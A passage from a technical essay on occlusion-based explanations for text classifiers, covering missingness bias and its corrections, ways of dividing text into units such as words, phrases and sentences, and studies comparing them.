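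Jain and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using a vision transformer, which can process an image with some of its squares left out. Later results on language models suggest that text is harder to handle than they thought. They had regarded it as the easy case because anyone can remove a word from a sentence.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each label on masked and on clean inputs:

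missingness bias = Σ P_masked(k) · ln(P_masked(k) / P_clean(k))

The sum runs over all labels *k*. P_clean(k) is the share of clean texts that the classifier labels *k*, and P_masked(k) is the share after random masking. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares, which equals 0 when they match and grows as they move apart. If a classifier labels 50% of clean reviews positive but only 30% of masked ones, the bias is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.082. If the masked share falls to 10%, the bias is 0.368.

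This measure is crude because it counts predicted labels and ignores the classifier's confidence. Masking any one of the four phrases in the invented review leaves the logit between 1 and 2, so the label is always "positive". The formula would show no bias, even though "The plot is" has a false score of 1.5. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

A high value can also come from sensible behavior. Suppose 60% of clean reviews are negative, and a classifier labels the same share negative. When the input is all placeholders, its best guess is always "negative". The formula gives this behavior a bias of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51.

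### Masking during fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues extend training on masked inputs to every possible amount of masking. Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it picks a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens. The validation data, which determine when training stops, also include a masked copy.

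They tested this with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on whole texts, but it took about twice as many passes through the data. The clearest evidence comes from fully masked texts, where a classifier can use only the length. It should do at least as well there as always guessing the most common label. Masked fine-tuning reached that level, but ordinary fine-tuning fell below it.

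A second check used a statistical test to compare the network's internal representations of masked test texts with those of validation texts. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar.

They also report that occlusion explanations of these models were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. They did not compare these models with ordinarily fine-tuned ones, because the faithfulness test itself masks words and would be unreliable on a model that can't handle masks. The result therefore doesn't show that masked fine-tuning made occlusion explanations more faithful. The case for an improvement rests mainly on the argument that familiar inputs give more meaningful outputs.

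*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns to generate text by restoring masked tokens. According to the paper, a leave-one-out score is meaningful only if the masked input is in-distribution. Pretraining with masks is meant to guarantee that.

But even a familiar mask can affect the output. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave diffusion language models short word puzzles, such as picking the adjective from three words, and added extra mask tokens after the place for the answer. The extra masks hid no information, yet the accuracy of LLaDA, a model trained from scratch on masked text, fell steadily as their number grew. Dream, which started from the weights of an ordinary language model, was less affected but still lost 6 to 8 percentage points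 with about 20 extra masks.

These masks prompt the model to write more text, unlike a mask that replaces a phrase in a review. Even so, the result is evidence that seeing masks during training is not enough to make a model treat them as neutral. Piskorz and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by training the models to give the same prediction however many masks follow, which suggests that neutrality has to be an explicit goal of training.

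### Correcting the output of a frozen model

Fine-tuning again may be too expensive, and it is impossible for a classifier that someone can only reach over the internet. Sridhar and colleagues propose a much smaller correction called MCal. It leaves the classifier's weights frozen and transforms only the logits:

corrected logits = W · z + b

Here *z* is the list of logits for a masked input, *W* is a square table of learned weights and *b* is a list of learned shifts, one per label. A classifier with four labels needs 20 learned numbers. Training runs the classifier on pairs of clean and masked inputs and adjusts *W* and *b* so that the corrected output for the masked input predicts the label the classifier gave the clean one. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. In timing tests, every training run took five seconds or less.

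The bias tends to change with the amount of masking, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend making a separate correction for each masking rate (10%, 20% and so on) and using the one for the nearest rate on each input.

The language experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, with up to 90% of the words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". The table gives the missingness bias, averaged over masking rates.

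| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuning on masked text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocking attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

Deleting words barely reduced the bias on one dataset and increased it on the other, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' assumption that text is an easy case. MCal reduced the bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA, without lowering accuracy.

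MCal had an advantage in the comparison with fine-tuning because it used a separate correction for each masking rate, while the fine-tuned model was trained only at a 50% rate and had to handle all of them. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much MCal improves explanations of text. Sridhar and colleagues measured explanation quality only on brain scans, where LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) did better with the correction. For text, they show an example from GPT-4o-mini in which the correction gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in a question about a drug's side effects. They say experts would need to check whether such changes are real improvements.

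In the invented classifier, a correction based on the share of words masked would cancel the penalty exactly. It would add 1.5 to the logit when "The plot is" is masked (30% of the ten-word review) and 1.0 when "Superb acting" is masked (20%). A single correction of 1.25 for both would leave "The plot is" at 0.25 and "Superb acting" at −0.25, which is still the wrong order.

Steps of 10% are too coarse for longer texts. In a 200-word review, a two-word phrase is 1% of the text and a six-word phrase is 3%, so both would get the correction for unmasked text, and their penalties of 1.0 and 3.0 would remain. For phrase-by-phrase occlusion, fitting a separate correction for each number of masked tokens would make more sense.

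Another difficulty is that MCal learns to reproduce labels rather than logits. On unmasked text, it can always lower its loss by multiplying the logits by a larger number, because the highest logit already belongs to the right label. On masked text, where the label is harder to recover, the best multiplier is likely to be smaller. If the two multipliers were 4 and 2, "The plot is" would score 4 · 3 − 2 · 3 = 6, even after the penalty was removed. Phrases with the same masking rate would keep their order, but scores at different rates could not be safely compared. Fitting only *b* would probably avoid this, though Sridhar and colleagues do not report trying it.

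MCal needs logits, which many online services don't return, and it can overfit when there are many labels and few examples.

### Whether it is still the same model

All these remedies face the objection that the explanation no longer describes the original classifier. Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both answer it by using the mask-trained model in practice and explaining that one. This works for a developer who hasn't yet chosen a model, but not for a person who wants to dispute a decision that an ordinary classifier made last month. Retraining that classifier and explaining the new version would not settle the dispute, because even models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input (Madsen and colleagues, 2026).

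Correcting the output stays closer to the original classifier, because its weights don't change. The most cautious version is ReCalX, which Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) introduce in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. It divides all the logits by one positive number, which depends on how much of the input is masked. This changes the classifier's confidence but never the order of its labels. Decker and colleagues tested it on images and tabular data, not on text.

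Such a limited correction can't undo a penalty that always favors the same label. With "The plot is" masked, the logit should go from 1.5 back to 3 in the original review, and from −4.5 back to −3 in "The plot is bad." Dividing by 0.5 fixes the first logit but turns the second into −9. MCal can fix both by adding 1.5, but this also lets it change predicted labels, and Sridhar and colleagues themselves write that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier.

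The objection is therefore sound for a classifier already in use, but corrected scores can still be useful. An uncorrected score records what the classifier did with a masked text, while a corrected score estimates what it would have done if the mask had been neutral, which is usually closer to what the reader wants to know. Publishing both scores lets readers see which highlights depend on the correction.

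Neither score is safe to take on trust when the classifier's developer has an interest in the result. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer can build a model that behaves differently on masked inputs than on whole ones.

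## Ways of cutting a text into phrases

Anyone using occlusion must decide where each unit begins and ends, whichever removal operator they use. The table shows how the usual options divide an example sentence from *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019).

| Unit | The sentence, cut into units |
|---|---|
| Tokens (BERT) | The / story / may / be / new / , / but / the / movie / doesn / ' / t / serve / up / lots / of / laughs / . |
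| Words | The / story / may / be / new / but / the / movie / doesn't / serve / up / lots / of / laughs |
| Fixed windows of three words | The story may / be new but / the movie doesn't / serve up lots / of laughs |
| Sliding windows of three words | The story may / story may be / may be new / … |
| Noun and verb chunks | The story / may be / new / but / the movie / doesn't serve up / lots of laughs |
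| Constituents (one level of the parse tree) | The story / may be new / but / the movie / doesn't serve up lots of laughs |
| Clauses | The story may be new / but the movie doesn't serve up lots of laughs |
| Sentences | the whole sentence |
| Chosen by the user | for example, only "new" and "lots of laughs" |

### Tokens, words and windows

Tokens are the easiest units for a program to mask, but masking one can leave only part of a name, as when "yl" is masked in "Sylvain". It can also leave a different word. Miglani and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", so masking "sp" leaves "ending".

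Using whole words solves this, but it still splits names and fixed expressions. Miglani and colleagues point out that replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast", a city in Florida, produces a city name that doesn't occur in real text, which may itself change the output. Splitting by word also separates "not" from "bad" and "serve" from "up". What counts as a word also varies between programs. Splitting at spaces keeps "doesn't" whole, while most parsers (programs that analyze grammar) divide it into "does" and "n't".

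Splitting a text into fixed windows requires no knowledge of grammar, so it works in any language that puts spaces between words. The windows are also equal in length, except for a shorter one at the end, so a constant penalty per placeholder adds the same amount to the score of every full window. But the boundaries fall in arbitrary places, such as the middle of "lots of laughs", and starting one word later would move them all.

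Sliding windows move forward one word at a time, like the grey square that Zeiler and Fergus moved across photographs, so any phrase no longer than the window fits inside at least one of them. The drawback is that the windows overlap. The 14-word sentence has twelve three-word windows, and most of its words appear in three of them. With two-word windows on the invented review, "is not" scores 3 and "not bad" scores 1, and both scores include the effect of removing "not". A tool that colors individual words has to combine these scores to color "not". Adding them gives 4 and averaging them gives 2, but neither number is the effect of removing "not" or any other part of the text.

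Another option is to mask every possible stretch of consecutive words. Du and colleagues reject this because most of the stretches overlap and the results would overwhelm a reader. The example sentence has 105 stretches, and a 200-word text has 20,100.

### Chunks, parse trees and clauses

Du and colleagues use grammar to find a smaller set of phrases that don't overlap. A program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then searches for two patterns. A noun chunk is one or more nouns, which may have "the" or "a" in front and prepositions or conjunctions between them. A verb chunk is one or more verbs with any adverbs and particles that belong to them. These patterns keep "lots of laughs" and "doesn't serve up" whole.

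As printed, however, neither pattern includes adjectives. "New" is left over in the example sentence, and only "cast" matches in "a wonderful cast". In "The plot is not bad", "not" and "bad" are left over as separate words. This is a serious gap for sentiment classifiers, because Du and colleagues found that adjectives contributed relatively strongly to predictions, while the typical noun contributed almost nothing. Anyone who uses these patterns should probably add adjectives to them.

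A constituency parser divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases, called constituents. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses every level of this tree, starting with single words and grouping them until each sentence is one unit.

Constituents are the grammatical phrases in a parse tree, but the user has to choose a level of the tree, and some natural phrases don't appear at any level. In the usual analysis of "The plot is not bad", "not" belongs to the predicate rather than to "bad", so the tree contains "bad" and "is not bad" but has no constituent "not bad".

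Parsers also make mistakes, especially with informal text. In unpunctuated text such as "plot not bad superb acting", a parser might treat "bad superb acting" as one noun phrase. The highlights wouldn't reveal the mistake, so it helps to check the phrases before reading the scores.

Clauses are larger and keep a negation together with everything it negates. They suit sentences with "but", where the two halves often support opposite labels. Du and colleagues define a clause as a sentence, or part of one, that contains a verb. By this definition, "Superb acting, a wonderful cast" contains no clause because it has no verb, and reviewers often write like this.

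### Sentences and units chosen by hand

Removing a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text. Du and colleagues tested their explanations only by deleting sentences, because deleting an irrelevant word or phrase sometimes caused a large drop in probability only because it broke the grammar. But a sentence can contain both praise and criticism, and a message without full stops may be treated as one very long sentence.

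Larger units are not always less informative, though. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) looks for concepts that a classifier uses, then masks words or clauses to see which ones express each concept. It finds the concepts in whole texts or sentences of at least six words, because the researchers consider one or two words too unfocused to explain anything. They also report that this choice heavily affects the explanations they can produce. Both sentences of the invented review have only five words, so this minimum would exclude them.

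Users can also choose the units themselves. Miglani and colleagues use the example "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", followed by a sentence about "his" interests, and treat the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as units. They suggest grouping features that usually go together, such as the city and state or the name and pronoun. A unit doesn't have to be continuous, since "Dave" and "His" are in different sentences. Choosing units by hand works well for a specific question, but it takes effort for each text and can't reveal evidence outside the chosen units.

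### A precursor for recurrent networks

Du and colleagues did not use occlusion to score their phrases. They worked with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network keeps part of the old state and adds something new. A phrase that runs from word *q* to word *r* in a text of *T* words gets this score:

score = W · [(h_r − A(q…r) · h_(q−1)) · A(r+1…T)]

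Here *h_t* is the state after word *t*, and *A* is the share of the earlier state that the network keeps while reading the words in brackets. *W* contains the classification weights for the chosen label. The term in the inner parentheses is what the phrase added to the state, and the last factor reduces this by what the network later forgot.

The calculation usually takes a single run and avoids the distortions of masking because it masks nothing. The intermediate states cancel out, so a phrase's score is exactly the sum of its words' scores. Occlusion scores don't have to add up like this. In the invented review, "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores 1, but "not bad" scores 1 rather than 4.

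Du and colleagues report scores for words, phrases and clauses. One of their networks classified the example sentence as negative with 99.46% confidence. "Does" counted slightly against that prediction, while "doesn't serve up" counted strongly in its favor. The formula doesn't work for transformers, because they don't pass a single state from word to word. Later methods still use grammar to choose the units, though.

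### MExGen: long units first, then short ones

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, combine several kinds of unit in one explanation. They designed their method, MExGen, for models that write summaries or answer questions, but its way of cutting text also works for classifiers. It can use several scoring methods, including leave-one-out. For summaries, the procedure is as follows:

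1. Divide the text into sentences and score each one.
2. Rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1, and select up to three sentences whose scores are furthest from zero. They must pass a threshold, which was 1/3 in one leave-one-out experiment.
3. Run a dependency parser on the selected sentences. It links each word to the word it depends on, forming a tree with the main verb usually at the top.
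4. Start at the top word and look at each branch below it. If a branch is shorter than the maximum length, it becomes a phrase. If not, split it in the same way from its own top word. The top word of anything that has been split becomes a phrase by itself.
5. Merge fragments that belong together, as long as the result doesn't exceed the maximum. The parts of a noun phrase rejoin, a preposition joins its object, and a conjunction joins the item it introduces. Other single words that have dependents can join a neighboring phrase.
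6. Score the new phrases and keep the remaining sentences whole.

In the experiments, the maximum length was ten words, not counting punctuation. With that limit, step 4 would probably divide the example sentence into "The story", "may", "be", "new", "but" and "the movie does n't serve up lots of laughs", which has nine words if "does" and "n't" count separately. Step 5 then attaches "but" to that clause and joins "be" to one of its neighbors. With a limit of five, step 4 would break that clause into "the movie", "does", "n't", "serve", "up" and "lots of laughs". The limit therefore affects whether a negation stays with the words it negates.

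For question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split only the highest-scoring sentence, and split it directly into words. The next table adds MExGen's leave-one-out runs to the earlier counts for a 200-word document, assuming ten sentences of 20 words each.

| Units | Runs |
|---|---|
| All words | 201 |
| Sentences only | 11 |
| One sentence split into words | 31 |
| Three sentences split into words | 71 |
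| Three sentences split into five-word phrases | 23 |

The 71 runs are one for the full text, ten for the sentences and 60 for the words in the selected sentences. This saves 130 runs, or almost two thirds, compared with masking every word. The other seven sentences don't need to be scored again, because a leave-one-out score doesn't depend on how the rest of the text is divided.

The drawback of this saving is that MExGen never tests the parts of a low-scoring sentence separately. In the invented review, deleting the first sentence lowers the logit by 1 and deleting the second lowers it by 3. If MExGen split only the second sentence, it would test "superb" and "wonderful", which both score 0 because each can replace the other. It would never test "not", which scores 3.

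A later version, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1, then splits only units near the top. This could cause another problem for classifiers, because a sentence with strong evidence against the label would normally stay whole. Selecting units by the absolute value of their original scores would fix this.

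In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 56.2% preferred mixed units and 43.8% preferred sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The hierarchy in PartitionSHAP

PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP library, also works from large units to small ones, but without a grammatical parser. It builds a binary tree by repeatedly joining neighboring groups of tokens, then divides the credit for the prediction from the top of the tree down. According to SHAP's documentation, the results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values that follows a hierarchy. Shapley values average a unit's effect over many combinations of the other units. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs needed for an exact calculation grows with the square of the number of tokens, rather than exponentially.

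A developer's notes on older versions of the code, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, show the tree for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The program sensibly joins "great" to "movie", but it joins "have" to "no" before adding "taste", so no group in the tree consists of only "no taste".

When the program reaches its limit on the number of runs, it shares the score of any undivided group equally among the group's tokens. In the notes, "great" and "movie" both score 3.89, and all six tokens from "if" to the final full stop score −0.167. Identical scores like these probably belong to the group as a whole, so they aren't good evidence that "movie" matters as much as "great".

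Mosca and colleagues found PartitionSHAP much faster than GrammarSHAP, averaging 2 seconds per explanation on a laptop compared with 183. They also found its explanations coarse, but they judged quality only by looking at examples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2025) removed the highest-ranked text and measured how much the output changed. By this measure, MExGen's leave-one-out version did better than PartitionSHAP on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The tasks were summarization and question answering, and the two methods differ in how they calculate scores as well as in their units, so the result can't show that grammatical units are better.

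### What makes a good unit

Removing a whole unit should leave readable text. "Superb acting" meets this criterion, but "The plot" doesn't, because deleting it leaves "is not bad". A grammatical phrase is therefore not always a good unit. The criterion matters most when the method deletes units, and less when it masks them and the classifier has learned to handle masks.

A unit should also keep a modifier with its head, the word it modifies. Otherwise, removing the modifier can give the text a new meaning, as when "not bad" becomes "bad". But scoring the words separately can help find errors. One of Du and colleagues' networks gave a 99.97% negative rating to a sentence that called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". "Terribly" contributed most to the rating, apparently because the network treated it like "terrible". A score for "terribly charismatic" as a whole could have hidden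 the mistake. It is safer to score the phrase first, then its words, and report both.

Finally, analysts should choose the units before seeing any scores. Even the ten-word invented review can be cut into consecutive phrases in 512 ways. If it is cut into sentences, the second sentence, which praises the cast and acting, outscores the first by 3 to 1. If it is cut into words, "not", from the remark about the plot, scores 3 and no other word scores more than 1. Both sets of scores are correct, so an analyst who sees them before choosing a cut can pick the one that supports a preferred explanation. Even an honest analyst can be misled by trying many cuts and keeping the most striking one, because this favors phrases whose scores the mask happens to inflate.

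MExGen uses scores to decide which sentences to split, which is acceptable if the analyst sets the parser, maximum length and threshold in advance. The same applies to methods that split a text where its parts interact least. MExGen also lets users pick the sentences to split by hand, so the scores can again influence their choice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2025) suggest that someone other than the model's developer should compute the explanation and choose the masked inputs. An analyst who thinks of a better phrase after seeing the scores can still test it, but should report that they added it later.

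## How the choice of phrases changes the highlighted evidence

Three ordinary ways of splitting the invented review into phrases give three different explanations of the same prediction. The scores below are in logits, and each phrase is removed by deletion.

| Units | Highest score | Second | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "not" (3) | "bad" (1) | 0, including "superb" and "wonderful" |
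| Phrases | "not bad" (1) | none above 0 | 0, including "Superb acting" and "a wonderful cast" |
| Sentences | "Superb acting, a wonderful cast." (3) | "The plot is not bad." (1) | none |

The classifier and its logit of 3 for the full review are the same in every row. Someone who saw only the word scores would conclude that the prediction depends on the remark about the plot, but the sentence scores alone would suggest that it depends mainly on the praise for the acting and the cast.

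The praise counts only in the last row because "superb" and "wonderful" can each support the prediction without the other, and only splitting the text into sentences masks both words together.

### Adding scores and masking together

Adding up the scores of individually masked words can give a different result from masking the whole phrase or sentence. In the invented review, the word scores for "not bad" add up to 3 + 1 = 4, but masking the phrase gives 1. The ranking of the sentences even reverses, since adding word scores gives 4 for the first sentence and 0 for the second, but masking each sentence gives 1 and 3. Interpreto also offers the mean and maximum of the word scores, but these give "not bad" 2 and 3, which don't match the masked score either.

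The difference arises because each word's score measures the effect of deleting that word alone. Deleting "not bad" can be split into two steps. Deleting "not" lowers the logit from 3 to 0, a loss of 3. Deleting "bad" next raises it from 0 to 2, a loss of −2, so the total loss is 1. The sum of the word scores counts "bad" as +1 instead of −2, because its score was measured with "not" still in the text.

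The classifier's rules explain the extra 3 points. The rule that adds 3 for "not" and "bad" stops applying when either word is removed, so its 3 points are included in both word scores and counted twice in the sum. The rule for "superb" and "wonderful" still applies when only one of them is removed, so its points are missing from the sum.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, require that a phrase's importance not simply be the sum of its words' scores. In their example, "not interesting", occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because removing it makes the phrase less negative. A reader who saw only that score could think the model treats "interesting" as a criticism.

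Shapley values, which average each word's effect over combinations of the other words, are better suited to adding. "Not" gets 1.5 and "bad" gets −0.5, which add up to 1, the same score as masking the whole phrase. This works only because no rule connects either word with the rest of the review. The proofs in *groupShapley* (2021), which covers Shapley values for groups of features, likewise assume that the model's output is a sum of separate terms, one per group, and that the groups are statistically independent. A transformer mixes information from the whole text, so its output is unlikely to be exactly such a sum.

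Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compared the two approaches on real classifiers. They used SHAP to rank sentences, either by masking whole sentences or by adding up token scores, and then removed sentences from the top of the ranking until the prediction changed. Masking whole sentences gave the better ranking in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. With BERT on film reviews, for example, the prediction changed after they had removed 61% of the text on average, compared with 68% when they added token scores. The test favors masking whole sentences, since it also removes whole sentences. But that is probably still the better method for finding out what happens when a sentence is missing, because it measures that effect directly.

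### Whether to divide by length

A longer unit can contain more evidence, and removing it usually disturbs the text more. These effects matter most when one explanation contains units of very different lengths, as in MExGen, which splits some sentences and keeps others whole. For example, an analyst might split the first sentence of the invented review into words and leave the second intact.

| Unit | Words | Score | Score per word |
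|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "bad" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Superb acting, a wonderful cast." | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

Before dividing by length, "not" and the sentence of praise have the same score. Dividing by length keeps "not" in first place but ranks "bad" above the sentence, even though deleting the sentence lowers the logit three times as much as deleting "bad".

The undivided score measures how much the output depends on a phrase. Dividing it by the number of words in the phrase shows how concentrated that effect is, which is useful when a tool can highlight only, say, 10% of a document. For most other purposes the undivided score is easier to interpret, because it is the change in output when the whole phrase is deleted.

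Dividing by the number of words also makes a unit's score depend on the neutral words in it. Deleting "not bad", "is not bad" or the whole first sentence lowers the logit by 1 every time, but the scores per word are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.2. Where a parser attaches "is" could therefore change the ranking.

Longer phrases don't always get higher scores. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) presents a way to find grammatical phrases by perturbing sentences and measuring how much a language model's representations change. Longer spans tended to get lower scores because the procedure perturbed less information. Scores were comparable only between spans of equal length. Although the study was about parsing rather than explanations, it is a reason to be careful with any standard correction for length.

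It is safer to compare a phrase with other stretches of the same length in the same text. The invented review has nine two-word stretches. "Is not" scores 3, "not bad" and "bad. Superb" tie for second with 1, and the other six score 0. A fixed penalty for every placeholder would not affect this comparison. The check takes only nine runs for this short review but would take many more for a long document.

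### Whether larger units leave more natural text

One of the main arguments for larger units is that removing a whole sentence damages the text less than removing scattered words. Rychener, Renard and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020). They removed a random sentence from each passage and, in a separate version, the same number of words from random positions. BERT then turned every version into an embedding, here a single list of numbers for the whole text.

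The Wasserstein distance measures this shift as the smallest average distance that one group of points would have to move to match another. Removing words from all over the passage gave a distance of 8.6 from the original embeddings, about twice the 4.1 from removing the same amount of text as a single sentence.

In a second experiment, they trained a classifier to tell altered texts from originals by their embeddings, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. With BERT on Wikipedia passages, the classifier was right 81% of the time when five words were missing but only 57% of the time when a sentence was missing, even though the average sentence in these passages has about 27 words. Missing sentences were easier to detect with RoBERTa. The classifier detected them 70% of the time on Wikipedia and 76% on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and newspaper articles.

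Both experiments removed several words from scattered positions, as LIME does. Occlusion removes a single word or a continuous phrase, which probably disturbs the text much less. Rychener and colleagues did not measure that case, so it is unclear how much more natural the texts would be after removing sentences instead of phrases.

They then tested whether using sentences as units improves explanations. The classifier decided whether a passage answers a question, and the sentence containing the answer counted as the correct explanation. Their method, GUTEK, removes as few sentences as possible in each sample and fits a linear regression, whose weights are the sentence scores. For comparison, they ran LIME on words and added up the scores in each sentence. The table shows the overlap with the correct sentence, out of 100, on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages.

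| Method | Units masked | Samples | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | sentences | 10 | 88.55 |
| LIME | words | 10 | 37.70 |
| LIME | words | 100 | 58.04 |
| Random scores | none | none | 24.64 |

The gap is large, but the correct answer in this test is a sentence, which favors a method that scores sentences. LIME also had a much harder statistical problem, because the average passage has 138 words but only five sentences. Ten samples are far too few to estimate a separate weight for every word.

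Other results from the same benchmark suggest that the small number of samples matters more than the use of words as units. A simple gradient-based method, which needs no sampling, scored individual tokens. Adding up these scores within each sentence gave an overlap of 74.74. On a second model, built for question answering, the same method reached 91.12, slightly above GUTEK's 90.53. Fine-grained scores can therefore identify the right sentence if the method estimates them well enough.

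Leave-one-out occlusion tests each unit once, so it avoids LIME's sampling problem. For methods that test combinations of units, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, and using whole sentences as units doesn't always keep it manageable. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of roughly 15 to 24 sentences, which still have between about 33,000 and 17 million possible combinations.

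### Agreement between models and between runs

Larger units might also make explanations more stable. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. On film reviews, the two BERT classifiers gave the same prediction 98% of the time, so their explanations should arguably agree too. The researchers ranked the units in each text with SHAP and compared the top quarter between the two classifiers.

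The two classifiers had exactly the same top quarter in 53% of the film reviews when the units were sentences, and in none when they were tokens. Median overlap was also higher with sentences on film reviews and medical abstracts, for all four types of model tested. But on Wikipedia articles it was higher with tokens for all four, by between 4 and 25 percentage points.

Exact agreement is much easier to reach with a few large units. A typical film review in this dataset has ten sentences, so the top quarter is only two or three of them. Two random choices of two sentences out of ten would match once in 45 attempts, while two random choices of 58 words out of 232 would practically never match. Chance matches are still far too rare to explain the 53% agreement, but the difference in difficulty makes the comparison with tokens less impressive. The advantage disappeared on the Wikipedia articles,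 which average 117 sentences. This suggests that it comes more from having few units than from using sentences.

A second comparison, between a trained classifier and one with partly random weights, is harder to interpret. A good explanation should differ between the two. The top quarter of sentences for one classifier shared nothing with the top quarter for the other in 49% of film reviews, while for tokens this happened in only 8%. But two random choices of two sentences out of ten have nothing in common 62% of the time, so a complete lack of overlap is weak evidence when there are so few units.

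Zafar and colleagues also explained each text ten times with the same classifier. SHAP samples combinations at random, so its results vary between runs. The median overlap between runs was higher for sentences than for tokens in all 12 pairings of dataset and model, by 62 to 67 points on film reviews. Much of this difference arises because a text has fewer sentences than tokens, and so fewer combinations to try. Ten sentences have 1,024 combinations, and SHAP was allowed over 2,000 samples, enough in principle to try them all. For 232 tokens, the same number of samples covers almost none of the combinations.

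Sentence scores computed by adding up token scores were less stable than the token scores themselves in eight of the 12 combinations. The improvement therefore came from masking fewer, larger pieces, rather than from displaying the results by sentence. An occlusion explanation with a fixed removal operator and no dropout gives the same scores every time, so masking larger pieces cannot make it more stable between runs.

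Whatever units are masked, some differences would remain between the explanations of models trained the same way. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) examines a class that a model can recognize only by the absence of a particular name, so no word in the text can be highlighted as the evidence. Masking has the same difficulty, because it can only remove words that are present. In the paper, how much explanations changed with the randomness of training also depended on the class.

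### What people make of different units

Zafar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some saw the plain text, some saw highlighted words and some saw highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlighting covered 10% of the text.

| Highlights | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Average time, Wikipedia |
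|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 2,292 seconds |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 3,134 seconds |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,047 seconds |

Highlighted sentences did better than highlighted words on both tasks, but on film reviews people were most accurate with no highlights. The paper describes the advantage of sentences over words as significant, but its tests of accuracy gave p-values of 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for several comparisons. The study measured whether highlights help people find the right label, not whether they reflect what the classifier used.

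People may judge a word's importance partly by the scores of the words around it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 crowdworkers sentences in which color marked each word's importance, and asked how important one of the words was to the model. The ratings depended on the colors of neighboring words as well as the word's own color. When the colors were random, a strongly colored word could raise the rating of the word after it if the two formed a phrase such as "New York", but tended to lower it if they were unrelated. The pattern was different with real SHAP scores, but neighbors and phrases still affected the ratings.

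If readers see "not bad" as a unit, like "New York", a strong color on "not" could lead them to overestimate the importance of "bad", which has a score of only 1. A single score for the phrase would avoid this but hide the difference between the two words.

Another possibility is to let users choose the units. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and lets the user select any stretch of text as a separate unit. In one example, GPT-4o-mini decides not to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The sentence scores highlight one sentence about the restaurant's specialty, steak tartare, and another about the customer's dislike of raw meat. They can't show whether the model took into account that steak tartare is the *only* dish. When the user separates "signature and only dish" and other phrases from their sentences, those phrases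 get high scores.

The new explanation also had a higher fidelity score, 0.96 compared with 0.77. This score measures how the output changes as a program removes or restores text, starting with the highest-ranked. Smaller units have an advantage because the program can remove the decisive words without removing anything else. Boyle and colleagues count the share of words removed rather than the number of units, because counting units would favor large ones, which take away more text with each removal. They acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because both the explanation and the test rely on removing text.

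In a user study, ten people made explanations with the tool. Four machine learning specialists then chose the most helpful explanation from sets of three: one made by a person, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP. They preferred the human-made version 64% of the time, MExGen 28% and PartitionSHAP 8%. This is promising for custom units, but the study was small and the judges rated helpfulness, so they could have preferred an explanation because it matched their own idea of what mattered. Novices also found the tool harder to use, rating its ease of use 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 from users with machine learning experience.

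### When finer units work better

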